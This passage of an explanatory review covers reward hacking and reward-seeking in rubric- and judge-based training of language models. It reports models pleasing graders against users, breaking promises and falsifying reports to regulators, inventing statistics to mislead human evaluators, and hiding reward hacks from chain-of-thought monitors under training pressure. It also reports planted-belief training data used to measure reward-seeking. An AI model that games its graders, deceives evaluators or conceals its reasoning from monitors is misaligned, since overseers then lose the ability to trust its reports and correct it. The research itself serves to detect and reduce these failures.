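However, the 78.4% figure partly reflects the instructions for judging without rubrics. Judges had to rate conciseness among other qualities, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness was also based on the number of errors, regardless of the answer's length. That may be the right standard for a patient, who could act on any one of the errors, but the lawyers in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, who had no such instructions, tended to prefer the longer answer.

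A test on HealthBench questions gave a similar but weaker result. Excluding ties, the judges preferred the trained model on 68% of the questions when they used HealthBench's rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 57% when they used no rubrics. The test used the same trained model as before, so HealthBench's rubrics had no influence on how it learned to write. HealthBench gives 22.5% of its weight to avoiding faults, but that may not explain the smaller conflict.

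The study doesn't establish that the bias towards inclusion caused the decline, because the researchers didn't train a second model on more balanced rubrics to see whether its answers stayed accurate and concise. They also ran each configuration with only one random seed, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs. The reference judgements all came from models, which may share mistakes with the judges under study.

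### Making errors cost something

Penalizing false claims can discourage padding, but only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose each fact on the rubric adds 0.05 to the score, and an extra claim has a 20% chance of being one of those facts and a 10% chance of being false. Without a penalty, each extra claim raises the expected score by 0.01, so the learner is rewarded for writing more. Padding would lower the expected score only if the deduction for each false claim exceeded 0.10. A single yes-or-no criterion such as "contains no false statements" is a much weaker deterrent, because errors after the first don't lower the score any further.

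The judge also has to recognize errors. If it often mistakes true claims for false ones, a large penalty for errors will teach the learner to say very little. Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics already gave 3.6% of their weight to criteria that checked whether statements were correct, and the share of these criteria that answers met rose only from 36.2% to 39.1%. Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics gave more weight to criteria about avoiding mistakes, yet removing them made no difference to the results.

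Some developers add a standard list of known faults to every rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that somebody has to write these criteria, and that they cover only faults somebody has already noticed. Its method scores a random subset of the rubric's criteria at each step, so that the learner can't tune its answers to one fixed list. This requires no extra writing, but it can't supply a missing criterion.

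Other methods change the rubric or the way its criteria combine. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training, while *MetaRubric* uses the learner's errors to revise criteria during training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups criteria so that an answer earns a group's credit only if it meets every criterion in the group. Like dropout, grouping can only work with criteria that somebody has written.

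### Learners that aim at approval

Even a faultless reward could teach a model to try to please the judge instead of caring about accurate answers, because both kinds of model behave identically as long as the judge rewards accuracy. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls trying to please the judge reward-seeking, and defines it as representing the grader (whatever scores or monitors the model) and acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards.

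Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model may skip difficult software tests out of a narrow habit, with no notion of a grader. A reward-seeker may behave well because it expects good behaviour to score well. In one test, researchers asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

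Researchers can't rely on a model to write down such reasoning. They also can't simply tell it what the grader wants, because it may disbelieve them or recognize a test. Højmark and colleagues instead trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The researchers then measured

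grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its users would have a negative gap. The documents must give the grader and the users opposing preferences, because a helpful model that read only about the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

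The researchers applied this test to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025. This version had reinforcement learning for capabilities but no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Its choices between those three changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

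In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete the task. One set of documents taught it that the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set taught the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
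|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late version would have seemed trustworthy in any test where honesty appeared to be rewarded. The pattern was the same in a second task, where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

To check the method, the researchers applied it to models whose tendencies they already partly knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two open models in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. The average grader gap was 86 points in the trained version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had developed a weaker tendency to cheat. The method was less successful with a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

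The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), cautions that its evidence for an increase in reward-seeking during training comes from one run of one model family, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on invented documents may also have side effects, and models didn't always recall the planted beliefs in complex situations. None of the experiments used a judge to grade essays or medical advice. Reward-seeking could still matter there, because a model that had learned that a judge favors long or confident answers could exploit that preference on any question.

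Reward-seeking is also hard to train away. Better judges and fuller rubrics reward good behaviour, but a reward-seeker that correctly predicts their scores will get full marks, so training has nothing to correct. Penalizing a particular fault may only teach the model that this fault now loses points. Some developers try inoculation prompting, telling the model during training that an exploit is allowed so that using it doesn't mean defying them. According to Højmark and colleagues, this helps only partly and can still lead to unwanted behaviour elsewhere.

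They recommend testing for reward-seeking throughout training. A sudden rise in the grader gap could be a sign that the reward has begun to favour something developers didn't intend. The test may stop working on more capable models, which might notice that the belief was planted and hide how they would otherwise have behaved.

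## When the judge knows less than the learner

Some faults don't show in the finished answer, however carefully a judge examines it. Suppose someone asks for an original picture and the learner returns an existing one with a few changes. The learner needs only one source to copy, but to rule out copying, a judge has to compare the picture with every picture the learner could have used. If there are ten million of these and the judge checks 10,000 at random, it has a one in a thousand chance of finding the source, even if it is a better artist than the learner.

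The general argument has four steps:

1. Training makes answers more common if the judge scores them highly.
2. If the judge knows at least as much as the learner about whether an answer is good, the learner's best guess at the score is also its best guess at the quality. It then has no better strategy than giving good answers.
3. The way an answer came about is evidence of its quality. The learner has this evidence, but the judge usually sees only the answer.
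4. For some answers, the judge therefore knows less than the learner, even if it knows more about everything else. Bad answers of this kind can earn high scores.

Having the human provide examples instead of judgements doesn't avoid the problem. A program that compares the learner's pictures with a human's would also have trouble detecting a copy, and a reward inferred from demonstrations still serves as a judge.

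There are three main replies, and each disputes a different part of the argument.

| Reply | What it disputes |
|---|---|
| Show the judge how the learner produced the answer | That the judge sees only the finished answer |
| Give the judge help | That a judge who lacks the evidence can't recover it |
| Wait for the outcome | That the judge must decide on the evidence available when the answer is written |

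### Wrong answers that people accept

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a learner's mistakes harder to spot. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training on scores from a model of human judgements. The researchers chose tasks with known right answers so they could count the evaluators' mistakes. In the reading task, the learner chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all 34 or so tests.

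The learners were seven-billion-parameter models that had first learned the tasks by imitation. For reading, the reward came from a model trained either on people's verdicts on similar arguments or on general chat preferences. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

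People then marked answers to 250 questions per task from before and after this training, without knowing which were which. For reading, 35 experienced readers had the passage and three minutes per answer. For programming, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes and could run the code.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
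| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the learner got wrong both before and after training. Approval rose in every case, but correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. With the task-specific one, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than chance.

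Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained learner's code, so the evaluators hadn't become careless. The wrong answers had become more convincing. The trained learner invented plausible statistics and argued consistently for one option, while the earlier version sometimes switched from one option to the other partway through. The trained learner's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators depended more on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

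### A challenge to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems when they reran the reading experiment with the original code. The reward model saw the question, the two options and the argument but not the passage, so it could reward arguments for sounding right without being able to check them. The learner's copy of the passage was cut off after about 480 tokens, though the average passage had about 5,000. GPT-4o judged about 87% of the questions unanswerable from the shortened text. In the reruns, the learner gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

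Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the whole passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the learner reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they saw no reward hacking.

They attribute the original hacking entirely to the missing text, but their results don't support this. When they kept the new model and the reasoning but removed the text again, accuracy stayed near chance, yet the hacking did not return. So the missing text explains most of the lost accuracy, but the newer model or the reasoning may have been enough to stop the hacking.

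They also didn't repeat the human study or test the task-specific reward model. The programming experiment had a milder form of the same issue, since the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the result. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from the original researchers, who defend hiding the passage from the reward model on the grounds that real evaluators often don't have time to check a long document.

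When the judge didn't have the passage, the learner became more persuasive without becoming more accurate. This supports the argument, but a judge without the passage is an extreme example of one who knows too little. The result is much weaker evidence about ordinary training, where a careful developer would give the judge the passage. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) argues more broadly that training on human feedback can make models indifferent to truth, leading to vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements), but it doesn't replicate this experiment.

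### Letting the judge see the work

The most direct way to help the judge is to show how the learner produced its answer. If a program records which pictures the learner opened, the judge only has to compare the result with those. But a learner that memorized a picture during training doesn't need to open it, so the record may not include it.

A developer could also train the learner to explain its pictures, for example by pointing out similarities to ones it trained on. But a candid explanation can lower a picture's score. If one reward covers both the picture and the explanation, training may favour explanations that leave out whatever would lower the score.

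Reasoning models write out some of their work before they answer. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that GPT-4o was much better at spotting reward hacking in programming tasks when it could read this reasoning than when it saw only the reasoning model's actions and outputs. Reading the reasoning therefore gives a judge some of the missing evidence.

A model's written reasoning becomes less reliable as evidence once it affects the reward. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in which a small training run put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

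Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Someone who only counted the suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run without this pressure, such words stayed roughly as common throughout, which suggests the pressure caused the decline. The first run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models.

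Google's result is a good reason to read the reasoning without scoring it. But that limits the reply, because a judge who detects a bad process can't mark it down directly. The developer can still use what the judge finds to repair a faulty test or rubric. Cheng points to another limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what its reasoning shows, but nobody knew this at its release because the relevant benchmark didn't exist yet.

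A judge could instead look inside the network with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers it calculates while processing text). Wen and colleagues tried a kind of probe that had detected flawed code almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write it, but on their own learners it did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that nothing in those learners represented the answers as wrong. If so, looking inside the network could not give the judge the missing evidence, because the learners didn't have it either.

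### Helping the judge by splitting the question

The second reply is to give the judge enough help to recover the evidence. Iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, does this by breaking hard questions into easier ones:

1. A person takes a question, puts several subquestions to copies of the current learner, and combines their answers.
2. A second model learns to imitate the person's part of this work, which is choosing the subquestions and combining the answers.
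3. The second model and copies of the learner answer many more questions in the same way.
4. The learner trains on the results until it can give such answers directly, without splitting the question.

The learner trains on the person's answers while helping the person produce them. At first the learner answers at random, so it is no help and the person can answer only simple questions. Once the learner can answer those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which the learner then trains on.

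The researchers tested the method on five artificial tasks. In one, the learner sees a rule for rearranging 64 items and must work out where an item will be after many rearrangements. To find its position after eight rearrangements, it is enough to ask where it will be after four, then where an item in that position will be after another four. Other tasks included finding the shortest route through a network and adding up the values of a function.

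The learner mastered all five almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. Conventional training needed tens of millions of examples with answers, while amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question. Amplification took about twice as much computing per question.

A fixed program split the questions in these experiments, using a method the researchers already knew would work. No person took part, and the researchers acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can usefully split real questions. The training set also included the necessary subquestions, which a developer would otherwise have to provide.

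In the picture example, "Is this picture original?" splits into ten million easy questions of the form "Is it a copy of this one?", and copies of the learner could answer them all. It is less clear how to split a question such as whether an essay's argument is convincing, because good paragraphs may not add up to a good essay. Mistakes can also build up. If an answer depends on two subanswers that are each independently right 95% of the time, both will be right only about 90% of the time.

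In the experiments, the learner imitated the combined answers. Christiano and colleagues expect that many important applications would instead train the learner on rewards from a judge made up of the person and the copies. The original argument then applies again, since this judge must know more about an answer than the learner that wrote it. The hope is that a person with many copies of the learner will know more than one copy alone. This seems plausible for a search through pictures but remains unproven for most expert work.

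### A critic that points to the fault

Judges can also get help from a critic, a model that looks for faults in an answer and describes them. For example, finding the source of a copied picture may take ten million comparisons, but a person can confirm the match at a glance once a critic has found it. A critic built from the same model as the learner may even have memorized the same picture.

The best-known results come from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024), for which OpenAI researchers trained a model to criticize code. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that weren't there. Reviewers working with the model found about as many bugs as it did alone, but made fewer false reports. This matters for training because a judge who believes a false report will penalize a good answer.

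Code reviewers can usually confirm a bug by running the program, but a critic's objection to a historical explanation may be as hard to check as the explanation itself. Wen and colleagues also point out that most studies of aids for human judges, including critiques and test-writing tools, hadn't tested those aids on subtle, misleading errors. Those are the errors that training on approval would be expected to produce.

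A critic's failure to find fault with an answer is only weak evidence that the answer is good. Suppose a critic checks 100 pictures, half of which are copies. It finds the source of 60% of the copies and never mistakes an original for a copy. It will clear 50 originals and 20 copies, so about 29% of the pictures it clears are copies.

In debate, models argue against each other in front of a judge, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a benefit when AI models give the feedback. Human judges may respond differently to a persuasive debater.

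### Waiting for the outcome

The third reply is to wait until the consequences are known before judging an answer. A weather forecast can be checked the next day. Christiano and colleagues give the much harder example of choosing between two designs for a public transport system, where each new result would take about ten years. Such delays are a problem when training needs many scores, and R1-Zero's training took about 5.3 million.

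Some outcomes are never observed. A city will build only one of the two designs, so nobody will find out how the other would have worked. No future event will settle why the Roman Republic fell, and an artist may never discover that someone has copied their picture. Luck also affects outcomes. If a patient recovers despite an overdose of bicarbonate, rewarding the recovery would reward the wrong dose.

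Quicker substitutes tend to bring back the original problem, that the judge knows less than the learner. For example, a developer could ask users whether they are satisfied, but Christiano and colleagues warn that a model trained to increase satisfaction might keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

*RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating the consequences of an answer before collecting feedback on it. This gives the judge a kind of hindsight without waiting for the real consequences. But the feedback can be only as good as the simulation. If the simulator lacks the information that a picture is a copy, it won't predict a complaint from the artist.

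### Where experts can still check

The argument is strongest when an answer's quality depends on something that isn't in the answer. But the quality of much expert work depends only partly, or not at all, on how it was produced.

| What the judge wants to know | What it takes to find out |
|---|---|
| Does each step of a proof follow? | Reading the proof, with enough skill and time |
| Does a cited court decision support the point? | Looking up the decision |
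| Does a legal memo leave out an important decision on the other side? | Searching the case law |
| Is a picture original? | Searching every possible source |
| Did the learner run the experiment it reports? | Seeing a record of its work, or repeating the experiment |

An expert can judge one part of an answer reliably and another part poorly. A lawyer can confirm every citation in a memo without noticing that the learner left out the court decision that defeats the memo's argument. With a separate criterion for omissions, the lawyer at least knows to search for them.

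Time matters as much as ability. In the reading experiment, groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers, but evaluators often couldn't solve the same task in three minutes. Giving evaluators more time for each answer would help, but no developer could do that for millions of answers.

A cheaper option is to have experts closely examine a small random sample of answers and deduct points for any shortcut they find. Suppose a shortcut adds 0.1 to the reward, experts examine 5% of answers, and they notice 80% of the shortcuts in that sample. They then catch 4% of all shortcuts, so the deduction must exceed 2.5 for shortcuts to lower the average reward. If the learner's shortcuts become harder to see and experts notice only 20% of those in the sample, the deduction must exceed 10.

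Such audits also create pressure towards shortcuts that experts miss. Similarly, Google's model came to mention shortcuts less often while its solutions showed more signs of them. The developer therefore has to keep measuring how much the experts overlook, for example by planting answers with faults that only a long search would reveal.
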